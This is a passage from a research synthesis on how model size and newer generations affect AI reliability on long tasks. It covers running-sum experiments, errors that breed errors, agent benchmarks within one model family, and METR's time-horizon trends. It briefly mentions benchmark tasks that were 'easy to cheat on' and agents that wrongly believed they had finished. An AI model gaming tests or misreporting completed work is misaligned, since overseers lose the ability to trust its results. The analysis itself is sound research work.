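The 50% horizon nevertheless rose clearly with size in both families. It was short even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, whose success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given a horizon of 69 turns. To fall below 50% within 15 turns, the model must have averaged no more than about 95.5% per turn, so its accuracy must have dropped soon after the start.

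The researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in a family, but the gains didn't seem to be diminishing. Seven models are enough to show that size helps on this task, but too few to give a good estimate of how much another doubling would add. The results also don't show what happens above 32 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 comparison, the 8B model often wrote out the addition where only the answer belonged, which counted as an error, so the gain from 8B to the larger models looks somewhat bigger than it should.

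Why would size matter so much for adding two-digit numbers? It isn't the arithmetic. When the researchers tested looking up and adding separately, the models were nearly perfect at both, even over many turns. Keeping a running total was harder, and combining it with the lookups was harder still. Sinha and colleagues speculate that a larger network contains redundant circuits that do the same job, so that their errors partly cancel. They tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote over many answers from Gemma 3 12B, but it helped only marginally. (The calculation with three attempts assumed independent errors, and a model's repeated attempts at the same step often aren't.)

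Larger models still outperformed smaller ones when both could reason before answering. In a harder version of the task, with ten words to add on each turn, the horizon rose consistently with size.

### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Part of the reason is that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its context already contains its own mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

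They tested this by replacing the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measuring its accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which points to the length of the context as one cause. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

Larger models handled longer tasks better, but not errors in their history. When the history contained no errors, accuracy on turn 100 rose with model size, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. These models also lost accuracy as the share of errors in their history grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of the useful ability to continue the pattern of earlier text. Larger models do this better, whether that text contains correct examples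 or wrong totals.

Reasoning before each answer did remove the effect. On turn 100, Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded these models for solving the problem, not for continuing the text. Another is that the software deleted their earlier reasoning from the history, so they approached each turn afresh. Merely prompting the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not help in the same way.

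Self-conditioning can't explain why larger models had longer horizons, though. The horizon counts only runs without mistakes, so the context contains no errors to imitate. The larger models must have stayed accurate for longer when the context was free of errors. Self-conditioning matters more for real work, where one mistake may not ruin a task but a series of them usually does.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether reasoning solves this problem in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with a wrong solution and told them to check the solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and it still fell when the models were told that the solution was wrong.

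| Model | Accuracy without a draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% |

These figures come from only ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, each attempted 16 times. Quadrupling the size of Qwen3 barely changed the loss, while the larger GPT-OSS model lost less than the smaller one. Across all their tests, Cheng and colleagues conclude that size does not substantially reduce the effect, although the effect was much weaker in the best proprietary models.

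The two results on reasoning are compatible. A reasoning model can easily ignore a wrong total from an earlier turn because that total doesn't help with the next lookup. It is much more likely to follow a complete but wrong solution to the problem it is working on. Long projects contain many errors of the second kind, such as a mistaken diagnosis of a bug or a bad assumption in a budget. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also finds that reasoning models, though far more precise overall, lack resilience to their own earlier mistakes.

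A single error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a record-keeping task and added 10 to a counter in one of its earlier answers. The model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. When each message began with a reminder of the true count, the model corrected itself within two steps.

### How far reasoning extended the chains

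Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four, while DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size, managed more than 100. None of their comparisons between model sizes showed as large a difference.

Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If step accuracy was constant, GPT-5 got 99.99% of steps right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 99.95%, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points produced a fivefold difference in length. These companies don't publish parameter counts, so the ranking can't show whether size mattered. Adding a list of numbers also doesn't have to be done in sequence, since a network could in principle add many of them in parallel. A repeat of the test with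 chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, again found that reasoning helped greatly.

Those counts are now out of date, and newer experiments use harder tests. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had GPT-OSS-120B compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a 32-character code. This takes 196 tool calls, and the model has to carry four large numbers from each call to the next without getting a digit wrong. With one hosting provider, it produced the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that reached an answer. If accuracy was the same on every call, this implies about 99.8% accuracy per call, even though the model has few active parameters.

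But 71 other runs with the same provider never reached an answer, and some of those were abandoned test runs, so the true success rate is uncertain. The result also depended heavily on the surrounding software. The success rate fell sharply when the software dropped the model's reasoning between calls, and it did not recover when the same reasoning was moved into the visible reply. A comparison of two model sizes could easily be misleading if the software handled their reasoning differently.

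Current models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that simulates events in a three-dimensional scene. When the sequences grew from a few steps to 13, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell to about a fifth of what they had been. They fell much less when the model worked through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI. Here too, something other than model size made a large difference to performance on longer tasks.

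### Do later experiments confirm the effect of size?

They mostly confirm its direction, but the size of the effect varies enormously between tasks.

Serval tested the same Qwen3 family, without reasoning, on a ledger of 400 records, where one job was to notice when a record had appeared before. Late in the task, the 8B model made its first such error at a rate of 1.3% per step, compared with 0.16% for the 14B model and 0.05% for the 32B model. Four times as many parameters cut the error rate by a factor of 28. That factor is imprecise because the three rates rest on 18, 5 and 2 errors, but the 8B model is clearly worse than the other two.

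The models in that experiment also had to count the records, and their counting didn't improve steadily with size. The 4B model lost count in 14 of 20 runs, the 8B and 14B models in none, and the 32B model in two. The largest model also tended to fail almost at once or not at all, which a constant error rate wouldn't produce.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on several artificial tasks and found a weaker link between size and step accuracy. Among the six open models (1.2 to 671 billion parameters), step accuracy had a correlation of only 0.36 with the logarithm of size. The constant-accuracy formula, p^H, fit the decline better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. Yet on long tasks step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so the formula can fit even when step accuracy is not constant.

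The most serious challenge comes from *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). In its main test, the model has to put a list into a given order by swapping neighbouring items. The paper reports the depth at which accuracy fell to 50%, where depth is the number of moves in the shortest solution.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Increase in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B: 20 moves | 70B: 28 moves | 40% |
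| Qwen 2.5 | 7B: 19 moves | 72B: 28 moves | 47% |

Roughly ten times as many parameters increased depth by less than 50%. Guo and colleagues note that these four models fit a rule in which depth grows with the 0.16th power of the parameter count. Under that rule, doubling the depth would take about 75 times as many parameters. Four models are too few to establish such a rule, but they show that a larger model can't always complete much longer exact tasks.

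One reason may be that errors become more frequent as the chain gets longer. Guo and colleagues reject a constant error rate in favour of one that starts at a baseline and rises with each step. Their illustrative values for GPT-4o are a baseline of 2% and a rise of 0.1 percentage points per step, which give a 50% horizon of 22 steps. Without the rise, the horizon would be 35 steps. If the rise stays the same, halving the baseline lengthens the horizon to only 29 steps, and reducing the baseline to zero lengthens it to 37. A larger model therefore has to slow the rise in errors, as well as start with fewer of them, to achieve the large gains that the simple formula predicts.

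The puzzle also requires the model to find the moves itself, unlike the running sum. If size helps more with carrying out a plan than with finding one, it would help less on the puzzle. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models, and Guo and colleagues let theirs reason in writing.

### Reading the work-task curves horizontally

Step-counting experiments usually report task lengths, while Mertens and colleagues mainly report success rates. Their regressions give task lengths too.

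In the regression that compares models by size alone, with x as the base-10 logarithm of the duration in minutes, the fitted lines are:

- small models: log-odds = 0.759 − 0.226x
- large models: log-odds = 1.294 − 0.318x

A 60% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.405. For small models, this gives x = (0.759 − 0.405)/0.226 ≈ 1.56, or 37 minutes. For large models, it gives 2.79, or 10.4 hours. The same calculation for release date uses the regression that compares new and old models regardless of size.

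| | Duration at 60% success | Duration at 55% success |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 37 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| Large models | 10.4 hours | 46 hours |
| Large divided by small | 17.0 | 9.3 |
| Old models | 27 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| New models | 10.4 hours | 60 hours |
| New divided by old | 22.7 | 23.6 |

These are calculations from the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues publish, not results they report. Large models match the small models' 60% success rate on tasks about 17 times longer, and their 55% success rate on tasks about 9 times longer. For new models against old ones, the factor is about 23 at both rates. (The joint regression shows the same pattern. For an old small model, being large multiplies the duration by about 14 at a 60% success rate and 8 at 55%, and being new multiplies it by about 19 and 25.)

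So the study that found a fading advantage of size also estimates that larger models can handle far longer tasks. Its flat curves inflate the difference in task length, because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. On 37-minute tasks, large models succeed 69% of the time and small ones 60%. The large models' success rate drops to 60% only when tasks are 17 times longer. If their curve were as steep as METR's, with a slope of −1.08, it would drop to 60% on tasks 2.3 times longer. In a chain with constant step accuracy, it would do so on tasks 1.4 times longer.

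For the same reason, most of the difference between the factor of 17 and the 40% increase in the puzzle experiment comes from how quickly success falls as each kind of task gets longer, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show that size matters more for office work.

### Where the two kinds of evidence really disagree

The work-task data support both the claim that size adds little on week-long tasks and the claim that larger models can do much longer tasks. The two are compatible, and which one matters depends on the use. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work at regular intervals and wants each piece to be right more often. The other wants the agent to work for as long as possible at a tolerable error rate. The share of pieces that are right can't go above 100%, so better models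 eventually make little difference to the first engineer, whereas the length of time an agent can work has no upper limit.

There is also a real disagreement about whether the advantage of size tapers off. If a larger model simply has a higher constant step accuracy, its horizon is longer by the same factor at every success rate. In the work-task data, the factor drops from 17 at a 60% success rate to 9 at 55%.

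The same disagreement appears in success rates. On 37-minute tasks, the small models succeed 60% of the time and the large models 69%, a gap of 9 points. If the tasks were chains of steps with constant accuracy per step, the large models would still succeed 60% of the time on tasks long enough to bring the small models down to 50%, so the gap would grow to 10 points. In the fitted work-task curves, the small models reach 50% at 38 hours, where the large models are at 56%, so the gap shrinks to 6 points.

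Both studies could be right, because they compare different models. Every Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model in the main running-sum comparison has fewer than 100 billion parameters, so Mertens and colleagues would class them all as small. Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters could help a great deal on long tasks while going beyond 100 billion helps much less.

The tasks also get longer in different ways. A running sum that is ten times longer requires ten times as many correct actions from the model, whereas a survey task that would take a person ten times longer still requires one written answer of at most 700 words. If opportunities for a fatal error grew in proportion to human time, a model that succeeds on 68% of ten-minute tasks would succeed on only about 2% of 100-minute tasks. The survey's overall curve shows 62% at 100 minutes, down from 68% at ten. Errors compounding at a constant rate per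 minute of human work therefore don't explain why longer work tasks are harder for these models.

Finally, the running-sum task gives the model a plan and has exactly one right answer. A model writing a training programme or a project report has to make its own plan, and many answers are acceptable. A report can still be acceptable with one weak paragraph, whereas one wrong digit in a running total makes every later total wrong. For this reason, Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude open-ended work from their claims.

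The step-counting results therefore apply best to work where a model must carry exact information through many stages, such as reconciling a ledger or tracking variables through a program. Even there, giving a model a suitable tool may help more than using a larger model. On the harder ordering puzzles, the 7B and 8B models solved about 17–18% on their own, and the 70B and 72B models solved about 25–28%. With access to a program that searches for the solution, the two small models solved 76–78%.

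## Does size help agents on long tasks within one model family?

In most tests, the larger models of a family complete more multi-step tasks than the smaller ones, although on one set of IT problems a model with 7 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion. It is much less clear whether the advantage of size shrinks as tasks get longer, because few tests vary both model size and task length, and one common way of measuring length is misleading.

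Most of these tests use agents, which are language models that repeatedly call a tool, such as a web browser or a database search, read the result and choose their next action. Agent tasks are closer to real work than keeping a running total or writing a single 700-word answer.

### What a same-family comparison holds constant

Models from the same family and release usually share a network design, most of their training text and their developer's methods, unlike the large and small models that Mertens and colleagues compared. If the larger model does better, size is a much more likely reason than it would be in their comparison.

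Models in the same family can still differ in ways other than size. Extra training text or distillation can make the small model better than its size would suggest, so the comparison understates the effect of size. In mixture-of-experts families, total and active parameters can also grow at different rates.

Later training on the task itself can matter more than model size. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tested models with 1.7, 8 and 27 billion parameters on workflows of three lengths, labelled 4, 8 and 16. After training on examples of length 16, the 1.7B model completed 17 of 20 tasks of that length, and the two larger models completed all 20. But a 1.7B model trained only on length 4 completed 5 of 20 tasks at length 8 and none at length 16. The paper warns against attributing differences between the models' results to size, partly because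 the 27B model saw eight times as many examples per training update. The workflows were also too easy to show how much better the larger models might be.

### Three sizes of one web agent

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison. The group, at Microsoft, trained web-browsing agents with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models of the same sizes. All three had the same training schedule and learned from the same demonstrations, which came mainly from an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At each step, an agent looks at recent screenshots, writes a short thought, and then clicks, types or scrolls. It has at most 100 steps per task.

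The table gives success rates on three sets of web tasks, from easiest to hardest. The last row gives the gain from 4B to 27B in log-odds, which Awadallah and colleagues don't report.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B (previous generation) | 73.5% | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| Fara-1.5, 4B | 80.8% | 57.3% | 27.4% |
| Fara-1.5, 9B | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% |
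| Fara-1.5, 27B | 89.3% | 72.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 agent (the teacher) | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |
| Gain from 4B to 27B, in log-odds | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Success rises with size on all three benchmarks. The gain in log-odds is nearly the same on each, and the small differences are well within the uncertainty of the scores. So size helped about as much on hard web tasks as on easy ones. The harder tasks in these benchmarks also took the agents more steps, though difficulty and length aren't the same thing.

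The gain from the new generation was less even. The 4B model beats the older 7B model on all three benchmarks, so better training more than made up for the smaller size. On Online-Mind2Web, going from the old 7B model to the new 9B one added 29 points, while tripling the size from 9B to 27B added 9. On WebTailBench, the hardest of the three, each added about 8. This is not what the work-task survey would lead one to expect, since there the generational advantage held up on long tasks while the advantage of size faded. (The new generation had a stronger teacher, more varied training tasks and better checks on the demonstrations, so it is impossible to tell which of these helped less on WebTailBench.)

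Because all three sizes imitate the same teacher, the experiment shows how much of a stronger model's skill each size can absorb. The effect of size might be larger or smaller for models that have to discover good strategies through reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also found a large effect in agents trained this way on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning tasks. With one way of scoring attempts, success rose from 33.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 62.8% at 7 billion. Larger models did better under every scoring method, but the gain varied by method.

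### Why the number of steps is a poor measure of length

Awadallah and colleagues also found that runs with more steps succeeded less often. At most run lengths, models of every size succeeded about equally often, and the larger models did better only in the longest runs.

The number of steps is a result of the attempt, not a property of the task, and failed attempts often take many steps. Step counts therefore don't by themselves show that size matters only for long tasks.

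Suppose each of 100 tasks takes 20 steps to complete. A small model completes 60 of them and a large model completes 80, and every failed run continues to the 100-step limit. A plot of success rate against steps taken would show the same curve for both models, with 100% success for 20-step runs and 0% for 100-step runs, although the large model completes a third more tasks. The plot would also make long tasks look impossible, even though all the tasks are the same length.

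Fara-1.5 showed a similar pattern. Failed runs clustered near the 100-step limit, especially for the smallest model. On tasks that all three sizes solved, successful runs were about the same length at every size. Other agents behave similarly. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 recent models on 191 tasks and found that a typical model took about twice as many rounds when it failed as when it succeeded. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 averaged 76 rounds in failed runs and 25 in successful ones.

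Even among successful runs, the number of tool calls a task takes varies between models. On the 102 tasks that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash both solved, the larger model averaged 28.5 tool calls and the smaller one 33.1. A task measured in tool calls can therefore look shorter because a better model did it.

So the larger Fara models' advantage among the longest runs may come from solving more of the tasks that need many steps, or from the smaller models getting lost more often on ordinary tasks, which adds failures to the group of long runs. Awadallah and colleagues offer some support for the first explanation. When they ranked the tasks by difficulty, the larger models solved more of the hardest ones, which tended to take more steps. But they estimated difficulty from how often the agents succeeded, so their ranking isn't an independent measure of length either.

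### When the experimenter sets the length

A fairer test fixes the length of each task before any model attempts it. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) did this with three simple games and Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In one game, the model removes items from a list one at a time, from left to right. In another, it searches a branching tree for a hidden value, and in the third, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes. A program can make each game longer and work out the best move at any point.

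Larger models did better in all three games, and success fell sharply as the games got longer. Rakhsha and colleagues then compared the models at similar success rates. In the first two games they used a rate of about 30%, and they had to give the larger models longer games to bring them down to it. This means the larger models had longer time horizons. In the grid game, the larger models' success rates never fell as low as 30%, so the researchers used about 75% instead.

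The researchers also gave the models a hint about the next subtask, which helped small and large models about equally. Replacing the record of earlier moves with a short summary of the current position helped the 4B and 8B models but hurt the 14B and 32B models. Small models seem to get distracted by a long history that larger models can use. If so, larger models do better on long tasks partly because they can handle a long record, and software that keeps the record short could give small models some of the same benefit.

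On very long tasks that allow no errors, a larger model can be several times as likely to succeed as a smaller one and still fail almost every time. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested models on documents that, at the longest setting, required about 61,000 tokens of output on average. The models were instructed not to reason first, and a document counted as complete only if every item was right. Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters completed 2 of 240 documents, and the 122-billion version completed 11. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, neither the smaller Nano nor the larger Super completed any. The larger Qwen model was more than five times as likely to succeed, but its success rate was only about 4 percentage points higher, so the apparent advantage of size depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in points.

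### How success falls as the workload grows

Business tasks have no obvious measure of length like the number of items in a list, but a reference solution can provide one. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings, such as finance, logistics and manufacturing. They made tasks longer by adding activities that depend on the results of earlier ones. They then had a program solve each task and measured the workload as the number of tokens in the program's tool calls and their results, so unnecessary steps by a tested model don't affect the measure.

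The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in full. The last column uses the 64K results to calculate the success rate expected at 1M, which is 16 times the workload, if each unit of work had the same independent risk of failure.

| Model | 64K tokens | 256K tokens | 1M tokens | 1M tokens, if risk were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 74.8% | 52.4% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 45.2% | 22.9% | 5% |
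| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 44.3% | 8.1% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 43.8% | 26.2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 10.5% | 1.9% | near 0% |

Every model did much worse on larger workloads, but the decline was smaller than a constant risk of failure would imply. This is partly because the table pools very different kinds of work, which flattens the curves. At 1M tokens, three of the five models still completed more than half of the tasks in the social-campaign and documentation settings, but none of the five completed any in research or manufacturing.

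The curves also have different slopes. Between the smallest and largest workloads, the log-odds of success fell by about 1.7 per tenfold increase in tokens for Grok and about 3.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both declines are steeper than METR's −1.08 and far steeper than the −0.27 in the work-task survey, although a tenfold increase in tokens needn't mean a tenfold increase in human time. Qwen3.8-Flash led DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the shortest tasks and trailed it on the longest. So models can differ in how quickly their success falls as tasks get longer, as well as in overall ability. The five models come from five different companies, so *SkillHorizon* can't show whether size contributes to these differences.

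Failed runs aren't always long. At 1M tokens, 54% of the failed final answers came from agents that had completed less than a quarter of the work and still had more than half of their allowed tool calls left, compared with 2.4% at 64K tokens. These agents gave up or believed they had finished, so measuring task length by their step counts would make the longest tasks look short.

Small differences in reliability can also build up over successive stages, as Sinha and colleagues found with single steps. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divided computer tasks into segments. By geometric mean, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, that gap grew to 47% against 16%. These models also come from different families, so the gap may have little to do with size.

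### "Simple scaling" does not always mean size

The benchmark paper *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that "simple scaling fails" on long tasks, where scaling means increasing the number of steps for which one model, GLM-4.5, could explore. The paper didn't compare a large and a small version of any model, so this result doesn't directly answer the question of size.

In *UltraHorizon*, an agent has to discover hidden rules by experiment, such as what each of five letters does when the agent moves onto it in a grid. Luo and colleagues gave GLM-4.5 between 25 and 150 steps. In the grid task, its score rose to 7.3 out of 100 at 125 steps and fell to 6.6 at 150. In a task about the genetics of an alien species, it did best with 25 steps, the fewest it was given. The researchers think the growing record of experiments overwhelmed the model. They got better results by clearing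 the record whenever it was nearly full and having the model reread its notes. The finding concerns how an agent uses extra steps, and a larger model might well use them better.

Luo and colleagues also report that performance drops sharply when there are more rules to discover. GLM-4.5 scored 34.4% of the available points with one hidden rule, 14.1% with two and 5.6% with five. But the available points grow with the number of rules, so the percentage falls even if the model finds the same number of rules each time. Its scores work out to about 0.34 rules found per run when there was one, and about 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five. The model still failed on the longer tasks, but this is weak evidence that its reasoning broke down because they were longer.

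### Where size made little difference

*Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026) tested small models that a company could run on its own equipment. The 60 tasks came from ITBench, a benchmark of problems in running computer systems. In 25 tasks, the agent had to find which service had caused an unexpected cloud bill. In the other 35, it had to find the cause of a technical fault by combining logs, alerts and a map of the system. Each agent had at most 12 steps, and each model attempted the tasks with three random seeds.

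The 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Alibaba's Qwen Coder all scored 33.9%, but the 32B model took 6.22 seconds per task and the 7B model took 1.45. The Phi and Mistral families also had mid-sized models that matched or beat larger ones.

This result is a real but limited exception to the usual pattern. With 60 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about 6 points, so a moderate advantage from size could go unnoticed. The best models in each family solved between 56% and 63% of the billing tasks but only about 6% to 10% of the fault-finding tasks. If almost every model in this size range fails the harder tasks, we can't learn much about size from them. The benchmark also has a 12-step limit, so it tests only short investigations. Wang and Woisetschläger didn't vary the length of the tasks, so the tie between 7B and 32B doesn't show that the benefit of size fades with length.

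The results for newer generations were just as uneven. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 and Phi 4 Mini both have 3.8 billion parameters, but Phi 3.5 scored close to zero and Phi 4 Mini scored 28.6%. Most failures in the Phi family involved tool errors or the step limit, not wrong answers. The researchers used the same prompts for every model, so some of these failures may reflect a poor fit between a model and the test software.

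### Size and generation on the same office tasks

*Beyond Task Success* lets us compare size and generation among much larger and more recent models. Its 191 tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code, and every model has the same 27 tools. In the 148 routine tasks, the agent follows known rules, for example when checking expense claims against receipts. In the 43 strategy tasks, it has to work out something it hasn't been told, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet.

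Only nine of the 27 models have comparable published sizes, from 309 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Among them, the logarithm of total size accounts for 68% of the variation in accuracy. When Liu, Tan and colleagues predicted each model's accuracy from the other eight, the figure fell to 43%. Size alone can predict accuracy poorly across families. GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, solved 30% of the strategy tasks, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro, about three times as large, solved 26%.

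Related models make better comparisons. Each of the first three pairs in the table has a cheaper model and a more expensive one from about the same time, and each of the last two has an older and a newer model of the same size. The gains in log-odds are calculated from the published success rates.

| Pair | Routine tasks | Strategy tasks | Gain in log-odds (routine, strategy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6: Flash (309B) to Pro (1,020B) | 66% to 84% | 19% to 26% | 0.97, 0.41 |
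| GPT-6: Luna to Sol (sizes undisclosed) | 53% to 75% | 21% to 35% | 0.96, 0.70 |
| Claude 5.5: Haiku to Opus (sizes undisclosed) | 78% to 88% | 26% to 60% | 0.73, 1.49 |
| Kimi: K3 to K3.1-Pro (both 2,800B) | 78% to 91% | 35% to 65% | 0.97, 1.25 |
| MiniMax: M3 to M3.1-Flash (both 428B) | 66% to 66% | 33% to 21% | −0.03, −0.60 |

MiMo is the only pair with known, different sizes. Pro has 3.3 times as many total parameters as Flash and 2.8 times as many active parameters. Pro's advantage is smaller on the strategy tasks, which tend to take more tool calls. This resembles the fading advantage in the work-task survey, but Pro had only 11 successes on the strategy tasks and Flash had 8. For all the pairs, the gains on strategy tasks have standard errors of up to about half a unit, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.41 could easily be chance.

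Anthropic's models show the opposite pattern, with a larger gain on the strategy tasks. Its middle model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did worse than the cheaper Haiku on routine tasks (67% against 78%) but better on strategy tasks (42% against 26%). If Sonnet is the larger of the two, either greater size can hurt performance on routine tasks or something about their training matters more than size.

The newer Kimi model performed much better than its predecessor without being larger, while the newer MiniMax model did not improve on its predecessor. Neither a later release date nor a larger size guarantees better performance.

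### Current pairs with undisclosed sizes

Leading companies now tend to release a range of models at different prices, which would be ideal for this question if they published the models' sizes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna are one such pair. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested both as assistants that guide a simulated person through household and workplace tasks. Sol succeeded on 31% of the 120 tasks and Luna on 20%. On step-by-step guidance and planning, the two categories that the researchers describe as long-horizon, Sol succeeded on 9 of 40 tasks and Luna on 2. Sol still led there, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because there were so few successes. Luna did better at warning people before they made a mistake, succeeding on 6 of 20 tasks compared with Sol's 3.

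Price is a rough proxy for size, because a model with more active parameters costs more to run. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), Sol scored 59, the mid-priced Terra 55 and Luna 51. Terra cost about half as much per task as Sol, and Luna about a fifth as much. But cost per task also depends on how long a model reasons before answering, which users can adjust. The company's *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) shows that for every setting of Terra, some setting of Sol or Luna did better at no extra cost or equally well for less. A cheaper model that reasons for longer can therefore replace a more expensive one.

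The most recent OpenAI pair is GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both from mid-November 2026. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models and found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place two months earlier (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

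If GPT-6.2 Sol is much smaller than GPT-6 Astra, newer methods made up for a large difference in size in about ten weeks. The cost figure doesn't establish that it is smaller, because a model can also be cheaper per task if it writes fewer tokens, runs on more efficient hardware or sells at a lower margin. GPT-6 Astra, for example, cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but used fewer tokens on coding tasks than any other agent that Artificial Analysis tested. The overall score also averages many kinds of tasks, so two models can tie on it even if one is much better at work that takes a person several days.

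## How much do new generations add on long tasks?

The length of software tasks that the best models can handle has grown about fourfold to 17-fold a year, depending on the period and the set of tasks. Most of this gain comes from higher success rates at every task length, and little comes from success rates falling less steeply as tasks get longer. The evidence is METR's series of time horizons, which become very uncertain above about 16 hours. Current models are already past that point.

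These figures give the combined effect of everything that changed between releases, including size and the amount of reasoning.

### How the doubling time shrank

Kwa and colleagues at METR published the first series in March 2025 and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

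| | First series | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges are confidence intervals. The 1.1 figure for the period since 2019 uses the older estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest.

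A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 131 days grows 7-fold. Some of that difference comes from the change of task suite, which altered the scores of old models. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320 minutes, so the ratio between them grew from 54 to 91. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

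The choice of period matters at least as much, as the last three rows show. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four differently shaped trends fit the 1.1 data about equally well, which is a reason not to rely on any single doubling time.

METR's third version appeared in November 2026, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives its doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, which works out to a tenfold increase per year. That is about 110 days, just inside the 1.1 interval of 107 to 161 days, so it isn't clear evidence of a further speed-up. (Some news coverage, including Newsroom America, gives four months as the rate in the original plot. The original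 rate was seven months, and four is close to the 1.1 figure since 2023.)

### How long are current horizons?

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
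| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
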